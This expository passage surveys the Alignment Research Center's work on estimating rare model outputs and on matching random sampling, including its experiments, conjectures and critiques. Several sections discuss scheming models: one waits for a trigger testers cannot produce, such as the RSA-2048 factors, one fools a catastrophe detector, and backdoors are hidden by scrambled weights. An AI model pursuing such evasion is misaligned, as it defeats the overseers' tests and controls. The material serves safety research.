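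There were eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, strings of Spanish word fragments, and "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The random tokens were independent of one another, so the inputs read like nonsense.

For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true output probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain sampling would nearly always return zero. They developed the methods on four kinds of input and tested the finished versions on the other four, with similar results.

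If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the loss was

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so the same ratio gives the same loss for a one-in-a-billion token as for a one-in-100,000 token. Underestimates are penalised more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates $\hat{p}$ through the formula $a\hat{p}^{\,c} + b$. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

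### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input has probability $p(x)$ in the original distribution and $q(x)$ in the new one, each hit counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

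Here $t$ is the target token, and the last factor is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that an input consists of two words, each of which is "red" one time in 1,000, and that the model outputs "tree" only when both are "red". The true probability is one in a million. A tester instead draws inputs in which each word is "red" half the time, so about a quarter of them are hits. The input "red red" had a probability of 0.000001 and now has a probability of 0.25, so each hit counts as 0.000004. If 27 out of 100 inputs are hits, the estimate is

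$$\frac{27 \times 0.000004}{100} = 0.00000108,$$

which is within 8 per cent of the truth. Plain sampling would need about a million inputs to expect a single hit. But the new distribution has to cover all the ways in which the event can happen. If "blue blue" also led to "tree" and the tester's distribution almost never produced it, the estimate would usually be too low.

Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately. It draws a batch of 256 inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position would raise the target's logit. It averages these scores with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more weight, and makes high-scoring tokens more likely:

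$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right).$$

In this formula $p_i$ is the original probability of a token in position $i$, $s_i$ is its score, and $T$ controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. If $T$ is 1 and one token scores 2.3 more than another, its probability relative to the other token rises about tenfold. The method draws the next batch from the adjusted distribution and continues for 256 batches. Each batch gives an importance-sampling estimate, and the final answer is the average of these estimates.

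ITGIS misses combinations of tokens. If a model favours the target only when the last two tokens are the same, for example, no token has much effect by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole inputs by the target's logit, $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The method cannot draw inputs directly from this distribution, so it takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under $q$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm that finds prompts to jailbreak a model. They ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and used the next 2,048 for the estimate.

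### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a simple distribution to the model's internal values or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the target. Unlike the previous two methods, it doesn't have to find inputs that produce the target.

Wu and Hilton included a very simple version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), as a baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input, and fits a bell curve to the results. If the shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, and the probability of a shortfall that low is about three in ten million. In practice they used a similar formula with constants fitted to the true probabilities.

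Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is closer to ARC's ideas because it uses the presumption of independence. It works with the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record these activations each time.
2. Rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average activations that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
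4. Split each recorded set of activations into the part that lies in this direction, $a$, and the rest, $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and calculate the fraction of combinations that would make the model output the target.

With $n$ recorded sets, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ gives the target}\big\}\Big|.$$

Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A program doesn't need to check every combination to count the successes. It can sort the values of $a$ and find which range of them succeeds with each $b$. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the output, the method needs about 32,000 observations to detect a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part affects the output, recombining them gives no advantage over plain sampling.

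### Importance sampling came out ahead

The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of input. Plain sampling would have returned zero almost every time, so Wu and Hilton used the best constant guess in its place.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (best constant) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
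| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant guess. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, the one-layer model with Spanish fragments. Its improvement over the constant guess also shrank as the models grew, from a 32 per cent reduction in loss on the one-layer model to 18 per cent on the four-layer model, while the reduction for MHIS went from 38 to 44 per cent. This is a bad sign for a method meant to lead to one that works on very large models, although three small models don't establish a trend.

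Giving QLD many more samples improved it, but it levelled off while still performing worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that QLD's main fault was the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent. The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS, but it didn't try them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

But the ranking depends partly on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that needs no adjustment because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high. QLD therefore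 did well when the loss heavily penalized underestimates.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a new method that also works with activations performed best, although it only tied with QLD on the two-layer model. The new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. At each step it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and varies them at random. Like QLD, it may reach some activations that don't correspond to any real text.

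These results make importance sampling's lead look less secure than it did in 2024, though the evidence on the rarest tokens is noisy. Even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits for a one-in-a-billion token, so the estimate treated as the true probability is typically off by about 48 per cent.

Both studies were limited to models with at most four layers, random input tokens and single-token outputs. A developer worried about one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton's actual concern was long sequences of actions, such as making a plan and carrying it out. They noted that a formally defined event can be broader than it seems. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering that the code has a bug when asked to check it.

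Researchers have since applied importance sampling to longer outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question many times. They steer the model's activations to make unsafe answers more common, then reweight the results, which takes far fewer samples than testing the original model.

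### What ARC concluded

Matolcsi, who made theoretical contributions to the project, calls the experiment a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method based on its ideas did worse than the baseline. He doesn't consider it conclusive, since these were only the first experiments, but he objects to anyone citing it as evidence in ARC's favour. He seems right, because beating plain sampling is a weak test when plain sampling returns zero. QLD also uses little of what ARC means by an explanation, so neither its successes nor its failures are much evidence about the agenda.

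ARC accepted the ranking but kept working on extrapolation. Importance sampling needs to find at least one input that produces the rare output, so it fails in cases like SHA-256. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate is based on the bad inputs that the search has found. An estimate based on activations could give developers a new way to make failures rarer. Hilton acknowledged that QLD uses only the very end of the network, and hoped for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it could look for the best possible algorithms and prove results about them, including some about rare events.

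Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) reports a clearer success on a different problem. Wu wanted to maximise the accuracy of networks trained on a simple algorithmic task. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same and so gives no direction to move in. Developers normally train on a substitute loss instead. Wu estimated the accuracy from the network's structure, which did provide a direction, and the resulting networks were often more accurate than those trained on the usual loss. He considered this the first compelling case of a deductive estimate outperforming a standard machine learning method, although the networks and the task were very small.

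### Whose probabilities?

Matolcsi also doubts that LPE would do much for safety, partly because it isn't clear which probabilities it should estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these properties appears in two out of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in eight prompts per trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, which could make the real figure far higher. Because this correlation is a fact about people, the model's weights may contain no information about it.

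ARC answers that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge. A full explanation of the model will include the fact that unkind prompts tend to be untrue if the model has learned it, and otherwise ARC doesn't need to know it either. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but points out that it gives up on predicting everyday misbehaviour, since a model probably hasn't learned how often users will provoke it.

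He also never worked out what ARC meant by "what the model knows". If the phrase means a scheming model's own estimate of how likely it is to get a chance to strike, then finding that estimate is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The estimate would appear in the model's activations while it was planning, and following a whole distribution through the network wouldn't help extract it.

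ARC sometimes spoke instead of what the training process knows, which Matolcsi found no clearer. The Alignment Research Center gives an example that makes some sense of it. Imagine a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula with 100 clauses, each of which is true for seven-eighths of random inputs. Calculating how many inputs satisfy the whole formula is probably infeasible. Treating the clauses as independent gives

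$$\left(\tfrac78\right)^{100} \approx 0.0000016,$$

which is right on average if the formula is random. If training selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, this estimate could be badly wrong. But training must then have used some information about the formula to select it. ARC hoped to run a second process alongside training that would collect the same information at a similar cost and use it to correct the estimate. It had yet to find such a process, so the idea describes a goal more than a method.

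### Triggers too rare to register

A scheming model could also wait for a signal that no test distribution is likely to include. Matolcsi takes an example from Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers can't produce these factors, although the model could easily check them. A random guess would be right with a probability of less than one in $10^{300}$, so even a perfect estimator would give a tiny risk, and a realistic estimator's errors would be much larger than that. Training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't change its plan to misbehave when it sees the factors.

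*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes the point and notes that a model might rely on a prediction about the future that its testers wouldn't think of. Hilton's talk suggests a partial answer, which is that testers may be able to define a distribution that they can't sample from, such as all inputs that a cryptographic function maps to a long string of zeros. Similarly, they could define the inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048. This would work only for signals that somebody had thought of, and only with an estimator that could handle such definitions. ARC believed that a more sophisticated form of LPE could deal with the problem, but Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal. Mechanistic anomaly detection at least avoids this difficulty, because it examines each case as it arises.

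Even for ordinary triggers, he expects it to be very hard to come up with a distribution of realistic inputs on which a model might misbehave if you can't name a single such input. The estimates would also have to be very reliable. Otherwise, training could lower them by exploiting their errors, without making the model any less dangerous.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good estimates may be impossible. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". Countless unlikely routes lead to that ending, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. ARC agrees that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, but again replies that it needs only enough accuracy to tell a deceptive model from an honest one. Despite this worry, Matolcsi thinks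 that training against much simpler estimates could be fairly useful, even if they don't represent real probabilities.

An ARC researcher who replied to him accepted much of this, and named tiny estimates "lost in the noise" as one of the objections that worried him most. Christiano still seemed to think that all the problems could be solved. The researcher thought the best case for the agenda didn't depend on LPE. He hoped for a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks, which would probably be useful for something, and saw LPE as a way to test and refine it. After further discussion, he also agreed that any realistic use of the theory would have to deal with facts that a model has learned from data and that can't be derived from anything else. He wrote that ARC's top priority should be to find and test concrete questions that would determine whether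 the agenda could succeed.

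## The goal of matching random sampling, 2025

In 2025, ARC settled on a single test for its methods. To pass, an estimate made by analysing a network must be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. According to its *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. A proof or an experiment could now show whether a method passed.

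*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes eliciting latent knowledge as an idea that made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. Hilton made a similar complaint about surprise accounting in *Low probability estimation*, where he said it had always been confusing why an explanation needed to meet those particular formal conditions.

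### Training against a catastrophe detector

ARC's intended use is a form of adversarial training. Developers build a catastrophe detector, which plays the part of the test $C$ in low probability estimation. It might be a group of GPT-5 instances that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. One program then adjusts the distribution of inputs $D$ so that the detector fires more often, while another adjusts the model $M$ so that it fires less often:

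$$\min_M \; \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

Both programs require an estimate of how often the detector fires, and sampling is a very slow way to get one when catastrophes are rare. Developers can't avoid the problem by checking every output once the model is in use, because the detector may take much longer to run than the model.

ARC gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the three are independent, so the detector fires with probability

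$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

A tester who doesn't know this needs about $10^{18}$ runs to expect a single alarm, which would take over 30 years at a billion runs a second. If she does know it, she can measure how often each condition holds separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results. That takes about three million runs in total, or fewer if she also understands what makes each condition true.

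ARC expects the structure of trained networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand in full, so it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can read. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most other research on interpreting networks aims for a partial understanding that a person can follow.

Better estimates would not help if the model could fool the detector $C$. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. A second detector, $A$, would fire when $C$ does not fire for an unusual reason, and training would push down the larger of the two. But nobody yet knows how to build $A$, and without it the scheme protects only against catastrophes that $C$ can detect.

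### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that good enough estimators exist. Let $M_\theta$ be a network, now including the catastrophe detector, with weights $\theta$, and let its input $x$ be a random string of bits. An estimator $\mathbb{G}$ receives the weights, some advice $\pi$ about the network's structure, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Random sampling with this tolerance would run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, or 10,000 times when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

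In its first form, the principle says that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a piece of advice, that together meet four conditions for every $\varepsilon$:

- **Time:** the estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- **Error:** its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling.
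- **Advice:** the length of $\pi$ is at most a constant multiple of the number of weights.
- **Method:** the estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

ARC limits the size of the advice because it wants to learn the advice while the network trains, so working with it shouldn't take much more computation than working with the weights. ARC also thinks this much advice should be enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have structure much larger than the object itself.

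This first version has a loophole. The advice could simply state the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The advice can depend on the weights but not on the context, and the estimator has to give the average over $x$ for a context drawn at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

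If the context has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts, and advice the size of a network can't contain an answer for each. The advice has to describe something about the network that is useful in many contexts. The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a context might be a program that the network runs, and advice written beforehand can't explain every possible program.

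A logic circuit with 100 input bits illustrates ARC's reason for believing the principle. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49 per cent. About 10,000 random tests would reveal the difference. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it, and the advice can point to that cause.

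The cause might be that several gates share an input. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the advice is that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator checks the 1,024 combinations itself. The number 502 needs no explanation because it is well within the range expected by chance.

This circuit also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If the estimator has time for just 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. ARC expects a much bigger advantage on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee one.

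Hilton wants the strongest forms of the conjecture to cover more sophisticated kinds of sampling, such as importance sampling. The MSP very nearly implies this, because a sampling program is itself a computation with random inputs, so the principle should apply to it.

The principle is meant to cover any computation, and ARC also states it for ordinary computer programs that must stop after a million steps. A single estimator that worked for all of these programs, given suitable advice, would work for every kind of network, since a network can be written as a program. In another version, which ARC calls "arguably bold", the programs are random and the estimator gets no advice, so it would have to find any structure on its own and eventually reach the right answer for every program.

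A generative model can turn random bits into realistic images or text, so ARC can handle realistic inputs by treating that model as the first part of the network. In Winer's simplest case, developers have only examples of the inputs, which follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. They can estimate the mean from the examples and calculate the network's average output for that curve. This is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same examples. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

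### What "mechanistic" means

The principle would be trivial if the estimator did not have to be mechanistic, because sampling itself meets the limits on time and error. The conjecture therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

Its standard illustration is a function that takes $n$ bits and returns a number. A simple heuristic argument suggests that the function's average is 0, and there is no other advice. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the function returns 1 on all of them. Sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer

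$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

which is about 0.0001 if $n$ is 20. It has learned the function's value on 100 inputs, but it has found no reason for the other million or so to behave the same way. If the function really does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

Winer's example comes from number theory. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 numbers are tested and their scores add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that scores are 1 and −1 equally often and are unrelated. The untested numbers then add nothing to the estimated total, so the estimated average is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

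The estimator can pick its 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, as long as it doesn't assume that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones. Its presumptions might be wrong, which would make the estimate poor, but ARC claims that someone could then supply an argument that corrects it.

The same rule applies inside a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they do so in general. Winer connects this with deceptive alignment, which depends on how a network's parts work together. No single neuron can be deceptive, so examining neurons one by one wouldn't reveal deception. He wants to break the network into simple, independent pieces that can't "conspire". Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that have no known correlation.

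Hilton said in 2025 that ARC's researchers could confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, with few borderline cases. But they couldn't write down a definition that others could use to check their judgments, and he thought one would make their work much easier.

In 2026 ARC spent about six months on a possible substitute. It conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling, even if only slightly. To measure this, add up an estimator's squared errors for every budget, from one run upwards. For sampling, the total is

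$$\text{variance} \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right),$$

which is infinite. ARC hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always have a finite total. Researchers, or AI systems, could then have looked for estimators with this purely formal property, without having to decide what counts as mechanistic.

The conjecture is very probably false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems for which they found estimators with a finite total. Shortly before publication, an internal OpenAI model working with ARC found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which was then verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Disproving the main conjecture may require an extra assumption about which calculations are hard.

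Even if the conjecture had been true, the finite total would have been an imperfect test. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which space their test inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often have a finite total but aren't mechanistic. The counterexample doesn't refute the MSP, which requires only that a method match sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider it weak evidence against the principle and stronger evidence against finding a simple formal version of it. They now call spending about a person-year on this work a strategic mistake, mainly because AI systems would probably soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

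### Explaining a network while it trains

Under the MSP, good advice exists, but developers still need a way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A program $E$ runs alongside the training program $T$ and sees the same random choices. As training builds structure into the weights, $E$ builds the matching advice. $E$ can take at most a constant multiple of the training time, and its advice must make the estimates as accurate as sampling, on average over training runs. If explaining a network took as much computation as training it, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

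Cryptography gives ARC a reason to watch training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that the kind of program-scrambling tool ARC assumed in its backdoor results can exist. Winer writes that if a network's weights were scrambled this way, ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless. An observer who had followed the network from the start could have noted each new structure before it became unreadable.

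The argument is about the worst case, since ordinary training is very unlikely to scramble a network so perfectly. Winer still thinks a method must monitor training if it is to work against a model that is trying to evade it.

In Winer's version of the plan, every fact the model learns also goes into the advice. If the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but would destroy the ozone layer, the estimator can use that fact when it calculates the risk of a catastrophe. Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is honest by design. He expects that developers would use the second model to align the ordinary network, which they would then deploy.

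The estimator may have to use some of this advice without checking it. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The explaining program has access to the selection process and can report the result, but it can't give a short proof that the network is unusual. ARC accepts this because the accuracy requirement already covers whatever advice the explaining program produces. If the estimator had to check the advice, ARC would allow it extra time in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights could take up to a billion times as long.

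The form of the advice is less clear, but ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without studying human games. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero's weights exactly, but it takes a very long time to run. A longer program might produce the same weights faster, and an even longer one faster still. The advice might be a series of such programs.

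*Competing with sampling* outlines a related strategy. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on anything that can't be compressed, then give it the compressed form of a structured network as advice. The hope is that a compressed network has no structure left that would make the estimate wrong. It is unclear whether an explaining program could find the compression as quickly as training finds the network. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of encoding structure as advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

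### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* lists three settings in which ARC wants to compete with sampling: random problems, worst-case problems with the best possible advice, and trained networks with advice learned during training. Almost all of ARC's completed results are for random problems, including the wide random MLPs on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. These problems contain no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice. This makes them manageable, but they therefore don't test whether useful advice exists or whether anyone can find it.

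ARC began with random half-spaces. A flat cut through the centre of a sphere divides it in half. Given $k$ such cuts in random directions, and a chosen side of each, the task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere is on the chosen side of every cut. This fraction is also the probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active.

The answer depends on the angles between the cuts. If the cuts were independent, it would be $1/2^k$, or a quarter for two cuts. But if the two chosen sides face directions 60 degrees apart, they overlap on a third of the sphere. With many cuts in many dimensions, there is no simple formula.

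ARC's algorithm adds one cut at a time. It begins with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by a function that is 1 on the chosen side of the first cut and 0 on the other. It then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, multiplies in the next cut, and so on. At the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. In $n$ dimensions, it uses the highest degree $d$ for which

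$$n^d \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In 100 dimensions, a sampling budget of 10,000 runs allows a polynomial of degree two, and a million runs allow degree three. The obvious way to find the closest polynomial takes time proportional to the square of the budget, which is too slow. ARC avoided this by building its polynomials from a different set of basic polynomials, called Hermite polynomials.

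Hilton reported a proof that, as the budget grows, the algorithm's error falls at least as quickly as sampling's, and an experiment in which it fell slightly faster. The experiment counted one term of the polynomial as equal to one random sample, although a term takes more computation. So it suggests that the algorithm would beat sampling at a large enough budget, but doesn't show how large. In late 2025 ARC had no general solution for cuts that favour some directions over others or for cuts chosen by a learning algorithm.

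In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* generalised the method to averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)\big],$$

where $F$ is a simple function and each $c_i$ is random. Several well-known problems have this form:

- For half-spaces, each factor is 1 if the point $x$ is on the chosen side of a cut and 0 otherwise.
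- For logical formulas, each $c_i$ is a random clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $d$". The factor is 1 if $x$ makes the clause true, so the average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- For the permanent of a table of numbers, which Christiano and colleagues had already used as a test, $x$ is a random way to take one entry from each row and column, and the factors are those entries. The average is the permanent divided by the number of ways to choose them.

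The general method alternates between a deduction step, which multiplies in the next factor exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable. The new idea is a rule for what the projection step discards. The remaining factors are random, but their distribution is known, so the program can determine which features of the current function they are likely to interact with. It keeps those features and drops the rest.

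The program treats the product of the remaining factors, $f$, as a vector and finds the leading eigenfunctions of $\mathbb{E}[f f^{\mathsf T}]$, which are the patterns that carry most of the variation in $f$. The largest discarded eigenvalue limits the program's error. This works well if the problem is symmetrical enough for the program to find these patterns quickly.

For half-spaces and logical formulas, ARC roughly matched or beat sampling, apart from factors that grow only logarithmically. It was further behind on permanents with entries of 0 and 1. *Competing with sampling* had counted permanents with entries of 1 and −1 as a success, but the 2026 work calls that case trivial. A ten-by-ten table gives about 3.6 million products, each equal to 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others. Guessing that they average zero is as accurate as taking 3.6 million random samples.

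### Networks with learned weights

ARC's first serious work on learned weights kept most of the network random. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the weights connecting this layer to the output. ARC wanted an estimator that could handle any values of those weights, given suitable advice. It also wanted a program to produce the advice from a full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

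ARC's method for random MLPs tracks low-order cumulants, but here the high-order ones may be the largest. ARC therefore approximates the network, up to its final non-linear step, with a polynomial in the inputs. The advice lists the polynomial's coefficients. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the sampling budget has runs, the advice has room for every coefficient the estimator needs. ARC believed a program could learn these coefficients during training.

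The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force. In November 2025, ARC was still looking for a fast enough method for layers that are large but not enormous. It didn't know whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice, and it acknowledged that the setting was narrow.

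Fully trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC had spent the most time on recurrent networks that give the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The table shows how well ARC could estimate the accuracy of three of them from their weights.

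| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 per cent | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 per cent | None that competes with sampling |

With two numbers, the second largest is just the smaller one. The possible pairs of numbers form a plane, which the smallest network divides into six regions with a simple formula in each. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers almost perfectly, with an error of about one part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only in a thin sliver where the numbers are nearly equal, which covers about

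$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the cases. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get that close. By surprise accounting, the explanation costs about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly as much optimisation as training put into the network. ARC therefore considers this network fully understood.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This is the largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands.

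The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others help calculate the largest number with one item left out. This helps with the task because when the 9 is left out of the list 3, 9, 5, the largest remaining number is 5, the second largest in the full list. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which is 99 per cent accurate, better than the trained one.

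But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximations, which were larger for more complex neurons. ARC had found a good way to do the task, but it couldn't calculate from the weights why this network is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

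People did most of this analysis by hand. ARC regards it as a warm-up for the automatic methods it wants, so the failure is only indirect evidence about those methods. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-weight network. It suggests scoring each method on many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, since an estimate for one network could be right by luck. It says that success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be "a major research breakthrough". Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

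## Estimating the output of wide random networks, 2026

ARC had much more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method for estimating the average output of a wide MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. For networks with only a few layers, the method is far more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of arithmetic.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. ARC hasn't done this yet and expects it to be much harder.

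### The problem

Each network in the study has $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. The inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Given the weights, the task is to estimate the average of every output over all possible inputs:

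$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[M_\theta(X)\big].$$

Each network has its own average output over inputs, which depends on its weights. The average over all such networks is zero, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. Most earlier theory of wide random networks describes the output for a fixed input over random weights, so it doesn't give the average for a particular network.

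The problem is manageable because the network is wide. Each neuron adds up hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, so the total closely follows a bell curve. Means and covariances therefore describe most of a layer's behavior, and the higher-order cumulants shrink as the width grows.

### From one layer to the next

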